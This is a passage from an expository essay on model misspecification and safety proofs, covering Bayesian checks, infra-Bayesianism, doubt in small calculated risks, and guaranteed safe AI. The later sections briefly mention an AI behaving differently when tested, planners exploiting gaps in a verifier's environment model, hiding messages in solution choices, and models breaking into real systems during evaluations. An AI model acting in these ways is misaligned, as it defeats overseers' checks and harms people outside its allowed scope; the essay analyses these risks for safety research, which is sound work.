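Gelman and Shalizi's own answer is to test each model directly against data. In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and looks at whether the real data resemble the simulated ones. For a chosen feature T of the data, such as the average, the check can be summarised as

probability that T(simulated data) > T(real data)

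A value close to 0 or 1 means the model hardly ever produces data like the real data. On the hill, model A would almost always give an average between 515 and 529 feet for 100 cars, while the measured average would be about 586. The check would show that A doesn't fit the data even if the analyst hadn't thought of slopes.

Gelman and Shalizi used such comparisons when they studied how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model gave the 50 states different starting points but the same effect of income. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. A model with a separate effect for each state then showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers made this discovery without using the probabilities of competing models, but they had to devise the new model themselves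 because the graphs did not supply it.

A check can reveal only errors that affect the chosen feature under the conditions measured. If the analyst has tuned model A's deceleration to the hill, it passes a check there even though it has no slope term. No check against the earlier shuttle flights could have shown which of Draper's first five models was right at 31 °F. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing a test is good evidence only if the test would probably have caught the error. Statisticians disagree about whether these checks are sensitive enough.

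### Weakening the update

Another response is to let the data count for less. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*:

new weight ∝ prior probability × likelihoodʷ

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. On the hill, w = 0.1 reduces the odds after 100 cars from 22,000:1 to 2.7:1, which is much more reasonable for two nearly identical models.

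In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen show that the ordinary update can fail to settle even on the least wrong model. They fitted standard linear models, which assume the same amount of noise everywhere, to data whose noise varied. As the sample grew, the ordinary update favoured models with more and more variables. Their method, SafeBayes, learns w from the data and tends to choose a small value when the ordinary update does this. They call the results on their data "quite encouraging".

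When a model is wrong, the uncertainty ranges for its parameters are generally unreliable. A smaller learning rate w also widens these ranges, but Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that one learning rate cannot in general correct the ranges for all the parameters at once.

Choosing w is difficult too. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) warns that too small a value prevents the analyst from learning enough. Posterior predictive checks are one proposed way to choose w, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that the proposed check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard Gaussian linear model. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), Wu and Martin's 2023 comparison of several methods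 found that none resolved severe misspecification in every case.

More importantly, weakening the update doesn't add the missing model. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that the weakened and ordinary updates converge on the same hypotheses, if they converge at all. With w = 0.1, the odds for A still reach 22,000 to 1, but after 1,000 cars instead of 100. The analyst could keep the odds from growing by reducing w as the data accumulate. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) describes a related method, the coarsened posterior, which assumes the data are slightly perturbed and is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to a power that depends on the sample size. The analyst is then less confident in A, but still has only A and B to choose from.

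### Making the list very long

Draper explains why we can't guard against a missing model by including every possible one, even for a series of ten tests that each end in success or failure. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results, and a model is any way of dividing the probability among them. Specifying such a model takes 1,023 numbers, whereas a model in which the tests are independent with the same success rate takes only one. Each further test roughly doubles how many numbers are needed, which is much faster than the evidence grows.

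Suppose an analyst treats all these models as equally plausible and then sees nine successes in a row. The probability that the tenth test succeeds is still one half, because for every model in which success follows nine successes, there is an equally plausible one in which failure follows them. An analyst who assumes independent tests with one unknown success rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible, gets a probability of 10/11 instead. Learning from the nine tests requires an assumption that connects them to the tenth, and that assumption could be wrong.

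In practice, statisticians use flexible models with priors that favour some patterns over others, such as smooth curves. With such a model, they could find the curve in the simple machine's output without thinking of friction. Gelman and Shalizi are sympathetic to these models but note that even the most flexible ones contain assumptions, such as the independence of certain quantities. A flexible curve of stopping distance against speed still cannot account for the road's slope if nobody recorded it. Jewson likewise concludes that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

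### Hypotheses that leave things open

The last reply keeps the list short but lets each hypothesis leave some questions open. Berger and Smith do this for what they call a "big surprise", in which the real system behaves in a way that no current model can capture. If p₀ is the model's distribution and the analyst puts the chance of a surprise at 20 percent, the result is the set of all distributions of the form

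0.8 p₀ + 0.2 q

where q can be any distribution at all. Model A gives a probability of 2.3 percent that a car needs more than 586 feet. Over the whole set, that probability ranges from 1.8 to 21.8 percent. If a decision is acceptable across this range, the analyst doesn't need to know anything about q. The analyst does have to supply the figure of 20 percent, and the data cannot correct it, because q could give them a very high likelihood or none.

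*Infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of learning and decision-making based on such sets. It is intended for agents in environments too complex for them to describe completely. Each hypothesis is a kind of credal set, and the agent gives each one a prior weight. For each plan, the agent finds the worst expected result within each set and averages these results using the weights. It then chooses the plan with the best average.

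Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. If an agent simply updates every distribution in the set, it may later want to abandon a plan that was best at the start. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by also keeping track of what the plan would have achieved if events had gone differently.

A partly specified hypothesis can be true even if nobody knows the correct equations. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the average stopping distance is between 450 and 650 feet and the standard deviation is at most 40 feet. Stopping distances on the hill satisfy this, even though the hypothesis does not include slope. A standard inequality then guarantees that at most 5 percent of cars need more than 825 feet, whatever the shape of the distribution. However, a sight distance of 825 feet is much longer than necessary, because 95 percent of cars on this hill stop within 639 feet.

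In suitable cases, an infra-Bayesian agent has a similar guarantee. If one of its hypotheses is true, the agent will eventually do about as well as the worst case that hypothesis allows. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the use of safety proofs for AI systems, suggests using imprecise or infra-Bayesian probabilities in environment models for this reason. With such a model, one could predict, for example, that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

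This is weaker than requiring the true model to be on the list, but at least one hypothesis must still be true. If cars on an icy hill need 900 feet on average to stop, the hypothesis about stopping distances is false and the 825-foot guarantee no longer applies.

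## When doubt about the model exceeds the calculated risk

The 825-foot guarantee fails on an icy hill because its hypothesis about stopping distances is false there. Anyone who relies on such a guarantee needs to know how likely its hypothesis is to be false. For very small risks, that probability can matter far more than the calculation. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; journal version 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued this for disasters that scientists had calculated to be almost impossible, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth.

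### What a calculated risk leaves out

Suppose engineers calculate that a dam has a one in a billion chance of failing next year. The argument then has four steps:

1. One in a billion is a conditional probability. It is the probability of failure if the engineers' reasoning is sound.
2. Their reasoning may contain a mistake that they don't know about. They can allow for errors in parts of it, but not fully for errors in the whole, because the allowance could also be wrong.
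3. The reasoning is either sound or unsound, so the probability that the dam fails is

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

4. Careful reasoning turns out to be unsound much more often than once in a billion times, and a dam whose safety calculation is unsound has more than a negligible chance of failing. The second product is therefore much larger than the first.

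The formula is a theorem of probability theory, and almost everyone accepts that engineers sometimes make mistakes. The dispute is about the sizes of P(unsound) and P(failure | unsound).

"Sound" doesn't mean perfect. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the problem requires, so the level-road braking equation is adequate on the flat and inadequate on a 6 percent downgrade. They divide soundness into three parts:

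P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid's path with the right theory of gravity can still choose a bad model, for example by ignoring the pull of other planets. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues prefer this division into errors of theory, model and calculation to the usual one between model and parameter uncertainty, which doesn't cover mistakes that people make without noticing.

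### Where extra effort helps

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning about the dam is unsound, and that the dam would then have a one in a hundred chance of failing. These numbers are hypothetical. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated risk. If the dam did fail, the probability that the reasoning had been unsound would be 99.99 percent. The table shows what happens to the total when one of the three numbers changes.

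| Change | Failures per 100,000 dams |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0001 |
| Calculated risk a thousand times smaller | 1.0000 |
| Half the chance that the reasoning is unsound | 0.5001 |
| Failure probability in the unsound case one in a thousand | 0.1001 |

A finer computation or a stricter limit on the strength of the concrete can reduce only the calculated risk, and making that risk a thousand times smaller lowers the total by about 0.01 percent. If a colleague checks the work and halves the chance of a serious mistake, the total risk also halves. The last row uses the numbers from Ord and colleagues' example, which give a total risk of just over one in a million.

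Even if the calculated risk is zero, the total risk is still one in 100,000. A mathematical proof of safety is a claim that failure is impossible if the proof's premises hold.

One might object that doubt could just as well make the risk smaller. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

P(failure) − P(failure | sound) = P(unsound) × [P(failure | unsound) − P(failure | sound)]

Doubt raises the total risk only if failure is more likely when the reasoning is unsound than when it is sound. If the engineers had calculated a risk of 10 percent, the same doubts would lower the total slightly, to 9.991 percent. But almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion, so doubt about a tiny calculated risk nearly always raises the total.

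### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Predictions reported in other accounts range from 4 to 8 megatons.

The lithium in the bomb's new fuel was about 40 percent lithium-6, which the designers knew would contribute to the explosion, and the rest was mainly lithium-7. In the usual account, which Ord and colleagues follow, the designers' model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy. According to the American Nuclear Society, fast neutrons can turn either form of lithium into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that serves as fusion fuel.

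This explanation may be incomplete. In 2014 the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* noted that the details of the miscalculation were still classified, and a list of research papers from Los Alamos includes one on "the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction". The consequences are better documented. The fallout made people on nearby islands gravely ill, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died in September 1954 of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

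If the usual account is right, the designers did not include the reaction in their calculations, although they knew the relevant physics and knew that lives depended on the answer. They could therefore have varied every number in their model without finding the danger, just as trying different reaction times would not reveal a missing slope.

Castle Bravo is evidence that this can happen to capable people in a hard science. It provides little evidence of how often it happens, because Ord and colleagues chose the case for its dramatic failure. The failed prediction was also about the size of the explosion, so it is evidence about P(unsound) rather than about the chance of disaster when the reasoning is unsound.

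### How often reasoning turns out to be unsound

For a rate, Ord and colleagues collected error statistics from several kinds of work:

| Work | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | A retraction, if every journal had the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Hospital drug administration | A wrong dose | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | A flawed result, usually from rounding or copying | 11% |
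| Spreadsheets in everyday use | An error found by an audit | about 88% |

The actual retraction rate was only 0.006 percent. The higher figure in the table comes from a statistical model, and Ord and colleagues regard even that as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. They expect risk analysts to be more careful than busy hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

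Critics can fairly call the choice among these rates arbitrary, since they range from 0.1 to 88 percent and none of them is about risk reports. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to group an approaching driver with all drivers or with drivers over seventy. Rounding errors in medical journals also usually leave the conclusions intact, so they aren't the kind of flaw that matters here.

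A partial answer is to count the places where the reasoning could go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. Even if the estimate per step were a thousand times too high, the chance of a mistake would still exceed the calculated risk.

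The collider's safety assessment did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

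Ord and colleagues use this episode to show that experts can miss a serious flaw. It also suggests that P(failure | unsound) can be small, because the safety argument was faulty but its conclusion still held.

### Error bars on the constants of nature

Measurements of physical constants provide a better record, because later, more exact measurements show how wrong the earlier ones were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical values with the uncertainties physicists had reported for them and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Draper's example of the speed of light follows the same pattern.

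Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, described how laboratories often estimated their error from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series can't reveal a bias shared by all the readings. Henrion and Fischhoff conclude that allowing for such errors requires judgement, and they compare the physicists' record to the overconfidence that psychologists find in people's judgements generally.

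Understated error bars distort small probabilities the most. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution, but the true standard deviation is twice the reported one. An error of more than two reported standard deviations should occur 4.6 percent of the time but occurs 32 percent of the time, about seven times as often. An error of more than five should occur once in 1.7 million measurements but occurs once in 80, more than 20,000 times as often. After many promising results failed to hold up, particle physicists adapted by requiring five standard deviations before they call something a discovery.

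Wider error bars are safer but less precise, and *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) discusses whether physicists should favour safety over precision when they state them. The record of the physical constants is indirect evidence about the dam, since it concerns measured numbers and not missing equations. But in that field somebody eventually checks the answer, and experts who understate their errors there will probably also underestimate P(unsound) for their own work.

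### Numbers that nobody has measured

P(failure | unsound) is even harder to estimate, because there is no archive of unsound dam calculations and what happened to the dams. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. The objection that the total of one in 100,000 is invented is therefore correct if the total is read as a precise figure.

However, keeping the original estimate of one in a billion also requires a view about how likely the dam is to fail if the reasoning is unsound. If P(unsound) is one in a thousand, the second product stays below one in a billion only if that likelihood is less than one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that, in practice, risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert opinion. They have no alternative when they must choose among options that include doing nothing.

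An analyst can also decline to choose a value for P(failure | unsound). If it may be anything from 0 to 1, the dam's total probability of failure lies between one in a billion and one in a thousand. Berger and Smith use the same set of distributions for a "big surprise", though the dam example puts much less weight on the surprise. Reporting this range is honest, but its upper end is a million times its lower end, so an owner who can accept a risk of one in 100,000 but not one in a thousand can't tell from it whether the dam's risk is acceptable.

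Another approach starts with the largest acceptable risk and calculates what people would have to believe to accept the project. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, which some critics feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound) must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the safety report is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

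Many physicists would call 0.15 percent too high, since a flaw in a safety report does not create a mechanism for destroying the planet. The calculation at least shows what they need to defend. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the report's physicists mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure that small has a negligible effect on the total. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, asks whether the theory behind the collider's safety could be as flawed as the work at Los Alamos.

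### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers face the same problem when they seek approval for a reactor's protection system or an aircraft's software. They present a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows how doubt about the argument affects the risk.

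Suppose an expert is willing to say only that, with confidence 1 − x, the system fails on no more than a fraction y of the occasions when it is needed. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails on exactly that fraction if the expert is right and on every occasion if the expert is wrong. Hence

P(failure) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is the formula for the dam with P(failure | unsound) set to 1, so the expert doesn't have to invent a value for it. But it requires very high confidence. If a regulator demands no more than one failure per 1,000 uses, an expert who believes the system is ten times better than that needs to be 99.91 percent sure. For a limit of one in 100,000, the expert needs to be more than 99.999 percent sure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

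The required confidence falls quickly if the expert can put an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an expert might be sure a claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they consider this harder to defend. In the example with one failure per 1,000 uses, the worst possible failure rate would then be one in 100, and 91 percent confidence would be enough.

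Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three strongly doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it would fail on fewer than one in a hundred uses, but the average failure rate implied by their beliefs was still about one in a hundred, because a small chance of a very bad system raises the average a lot. The study was small, and its main purpose was to find out whether experts' beliefs are lopsided in this way.

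British regulators commonly require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues want a second rule, that confidence in the claim should be as high as reasonably practicable. This rule would give credit for checks that leave the system unchanged but make a hidden flaw less likely. Testing can also raise confidence. If the expert with 91 percent confidence puts the remaining 9 percent of belief on a failure rate of one in a hundred, 500 realistic tests without a failure reduce that doubt to 0.07 percent, whatever might have been wrong with the argument. A dam cannot be tested for a billion years, so this remedy works only for failure rates high enough to observe.

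Safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on confidence at all, and critics have built examples in which proposed methods give odd results. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues say that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim and will continue to need expert judgement. They therefore elicit a few simple beliefs from the expert and assume the worst about whatever those beliefs leave open.

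### Does the argument apply to everything?

Any calculation might be wrong, including one showing that it is safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that this doubt is not a reason to avoid every action, even when it exceeds the calculated risk. They reason that nobody knows a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

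The formula also implies that doubt makes a large difference only if failure is much more likely when the reasoning is unsound. A lottery ticket may have a one in 100 million chance of winning. The draw might not be fair, but someone with no idea which tickets it favours should still give this one the same chance, so small probabilities can be trustworthy. A dam is different because water is pressing on it and other dams have failed. If the safety calculation is worthless, engineers can judge the risk only from that experience.

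The argument also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take calculated risks at face value. The total for the dam is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁶

which is still a thousand times the calculated risk.

People can reduce doubt about a model, though some always remains. Ord and colleagues recommend having other researchers repeat the calculations and appointing a team to argue that the danger is real. A model that predicts rare disasters may also predict smaller, more common ones, and people can check those predictions against experience.

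They give the most weight to independent arguments for the same conclusion. The safety analysis of black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might produce had three. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

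For the dam, if a second argument had its own one in a thousand chance of being unsound and shared no weakness with the first, the probability that both are unsound would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about one in 90 million. If both arguments rely on the same survey of the rock under the dam, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the survey is badly wrong, the total risk is at least one in a million, however many further arguments rely on that survey.

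## Safety proofs for AI systems in an open-ended world

The dam's total risk could not fall below one in a million because every argument for its safety relied on the same survey of the rock. A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe has a similar weakness. Even if its steps are almost free of mistakes, they all rely on one description of the system's surroundings. If the system acts among people, in places nobody has fully described, possible errors in that description could be the largest source of doubt about the proof.

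### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

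A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The *environment model*, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, describes the effects of each action the AI might take. The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* establishes how far the AI satisfies the specification, assuming the environment model is right. Its result may be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

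In the formal definition, the environment model m takes the current state of the world and the AI's action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can contain a credal set. For each policy π (a rule for choosing the AI's actions), the specification gives a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates.

Suppose an environment model for a self-driving car puts the probability that a pedestrian steps out during a trip anywhere between 0 and 0.01. If somebody does step out, the car fails to stop in time with probability 0.001. The highest probability of a collision that the model allows is then

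0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000 trips. A car that must stay below one in 50,000 passes.

Without an environment model, the verifier could check only the car's outputs, for example that it never accelerates and brakes at once. To check whether anyone gets hurt, it also needs a description of their effects. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. It can leave out everything else, such as the car's colour. But somebody has to decide what is relevant, and an engineer who has never thought of slopes will leave them out without noticing.

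### Six levels of environment model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models by how much safety they would provide if developers managed to build them. The last column of the table is an assessment of what could still go wrong.

| Level | Environment model | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the AI's design contain hidden assumptions about the world | Nobody has written the assumptions down |
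| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect | It can be confidently wrong in new situations |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | The test cannot reveal a mechanism that nobody has proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts may all overlook the same thing |
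| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Starting conditions, and anything outside the region modelled |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | Few useful specifications do |

Level 5 is possible for some properties of the AI's outputs, such as a limit on how far the steering wheel turns. It is impossible for the property that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle, because the road could be icy.

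Level 4 would remove most doubt about the equations. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that physicists' best theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity are irrelevant to today's AI systems. They accept that producing and checking such models would take an immense amount of computation. A proof at this level would also have to guarantee that the AI never creates conditions outside the domain where the theories hold.

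Engineers might describe a system's sensors very rigorously but use a weaker model for the people around it. A claim about what happens to those people is then only as reliable as the weaker model.

### The argument that the model's error dominates

The case for worrying mainly about the environment model has four premises:

1. A safety proof is conditional on its environment model.
2. People can make the checking of proofs extremely reliable.
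3. Nothing inside the proof can limit the error in the model.
4. In an open-ended world, that error is large.

If all four are true, further work on the proof hardly reduces the total risk. Suppose the proof checker has a one in a million chance of accepting a false proof, and the model has a one in a hundred chance of omitting something that matters. Then about 99.99 percent of the risk comes from the model. If the model's chance were one in 100 million instead, most of the risk would come from the checker.

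The proof is conditional on the model by definition, since φ(π, m) depends on the model m and not on the real world. It is also conditional on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it would be hard to define "harmful" advice from a chatbot, because people disagree about edge cases and the effects of advice depend on many facts about the world. For such a system, the specification could be a bigger source of error than the environment model. The model also limits the specification, because nobody can write a rule against hearing damage if the model has no variable for noise.

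**Proof checking can be very reliable.** Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to understand only those lines, not the proof. An untrusted AI can search for the proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government-funded research programme, Ammann expects that as this search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems but spent it on better tools instead. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the programme's funder, ARIA, Dalrymple explained that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the same skills anyway.

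However, the definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows weaker verifiers. Some are guaranteed only to approach the right estimate of the risk if they run for long enough. If somebody stops such a verifier after a week, it may have missed an entire way for the system to fail. Premise 2 holds for checked proofs, but it may be impossible to find one for a large neural network.

**The proof cannot limit the model's error.** An engineer who worries about hills can add every slope up to 6 percent to the braking model and prove that the car stops safely if obstacles are visible from 590 feet. The new theorem covers more roads, but it assumes that no road is steeper than 6 percent. Adding a margin for steeper roads would only create another assumption. People may still be able to limit the error with evidence from outside the proof, such as surveyors' measurements of the roads.

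That outside work is harder with today's learned models. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that these models often omit operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints. A model may learn from data that crashes are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and a correlation may not be enough to determine those causal effects.

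The argument depends mostly on the premise that the error is large in an open-ended world, which is much more plausible for some applications than for others. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that translates software from one programming language to another. Its environment model consists of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In another example, an AI diagnoses diseases, and its environment model has to describe the human body and the outside causes of illness.

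There is some evidence that models of fairly closed environments can be good enough. Ammann reports that in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in a neighbouring row, which a proof about the software alone would miss. People can also be wrong about where the environment ends. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests that staff wrongly assumed had no internet access.

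### What an open world adds

An open environment contains people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. The difficulty is deciding which actions to list. A car at 20 miles per hour needs 101 feet to stop, given the reaction time of 2.2 seconds and deceleration of 11.8 feet per second per second used in the earlier braking example. If the list includes a pedestrian stepping out at any distance, only a stationary car is provably safe. If the list leaves out pedestrians who step out within the car's stopping distance, the moving car can be proved safe, but the proof will not cover the person who eventually does so.

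Some people will look for the model's mistakes, so how often a condition occurs in ordinary use does not predict how often it will occur under attack. Suppose the model is wrong about one road in 10,000. A car on a randomly chosen road has a 0.01 percent chance of meeting the error, but an attacker who knows about that road can send the car there every time.

Things also happen that nobody included in the model. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich commented that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the proof would need a perfect account of what its makers do not know. This overstates the requirement, because an account that exaggerates the makers' ignorance would also work, as long as it does not leave out what actually happens. But no list of specific possibilities can include what philosophers call unconceived alternatives, so the account has to be broad enough to cover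 events that nobody has described.

The AI can change the world that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A model fitted to traffic from before the cars arrived would then become less accurate. The same could happen if thousands of cars took a road because the model classed it as quiet. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

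### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

An AI that makes plans creates a further problem because it favors some actions over others. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the dangers of learned environment models, points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. How often this happens depends on both the model's average accuracy and which actions the system prefers.

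Suppose a planning system compares 20,000 plans for running a chemical plant. Half of the plans are harmless and half would poison the river. The environment model predicts the harm from 99.9 percent of the harmful plans and raises no false alarms, so the verifier approves 10,000 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones. An approved plan picked at random has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful.

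But the planner picks the most profitable plan. If harm and profit are unrelated, the probability that this plan is harmful remains 0.1 percent. If the ten harmful plans are more profitable than all the harmless ones because they skip waste treatment, the planner will always pick a harmful plan. Making the model ten times better would leave one harmful plan, and the planner would still pick it.

Ranking plans by profit is enough to lead the planner to gaps in the model, even if nobody designed it to look for them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar effect in specifications, known as Goodhart's law. A measurable stand-in for harm may be reliable in ordinary situations but become unreliable once an AI optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI is a strong planner. Judging by the chemical works example, the same may be true of the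 environment model. A very capable AI might also know things about the river that the verifier's model leaves out, and could then exploit the gap deliberately.

As a partial defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, so it cannot hide a message or a trick in its choice among solutions. This doesn't help at the chemical works if the task is to find the most profitable approved plan, because the only correct answer is harmful.

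### The probability that the model stays right

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubt about the environment model weakens a proof. Suppose the AI takes n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the proof covers all n steps, the probability that the AI satisfies the specification in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model has a probability ε = 0.001 of being wrong at each of n = 1,000 independent steps, the probability that it is right at every step is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A safety proof that relies on the model therefore guarantees only a 37 percent probability of safety over the whole run. The true probability may be much higher, because the AI can behave safely even when the model is wrong. If only one model error in a hundred leads to harm, the probability of safety is about 99 percent.

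The formula multiplies the probabilities for the separate steps, which is correct if the errors are independent, but often they are not. For example, whether a missing slope term matters on this car's roads is a single unknown shared by all thousand steps. If the whole doubt of 0.001 concerns one such unknown, the probability that the model is right throughout is 0.999, regardless of the number of steps.

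Dependence between errors can also make the probability of an error-free run lower than the formula gives. If each run contains exactly one error, equally likely to come at any of the 1,000 steps, the model is wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, yet no run is error-free. The formula is therefore a true lower limit only if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given that there has been no error so far. The table shows the probability of an error-free run, with ε = 0.001 throughout.

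| Steps | Independent errors | One shared unknown | Never more than one error per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.999 | 0 |

Pedestrians who walk into the road without warning are probably close to the independent case, while a wrong equation is closer to the shared one. The length of a time step also matters. If a car's computer takes ten steps a second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. If the model omits ice at one step, it almost certainly still omits it a tenth of a second later, so treating those steps as independent would greatly exaggerate the danger.

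The shared case is sometimes worse, however. If 10,000 cars use the same environment model, there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is wrong for all of them at once, as with the weapons of doubtful design. If each car instead had an independent 0.1 percent chance of error, about ten cars would be affected. A society that can cope with ten accidents but not with 10,000 on the same day should prefer independent errors.

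Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This reduces n, which helps with independent errors, but it doesn't help with a shared error if the second verification uses the same model.

### What evidence could fix ε

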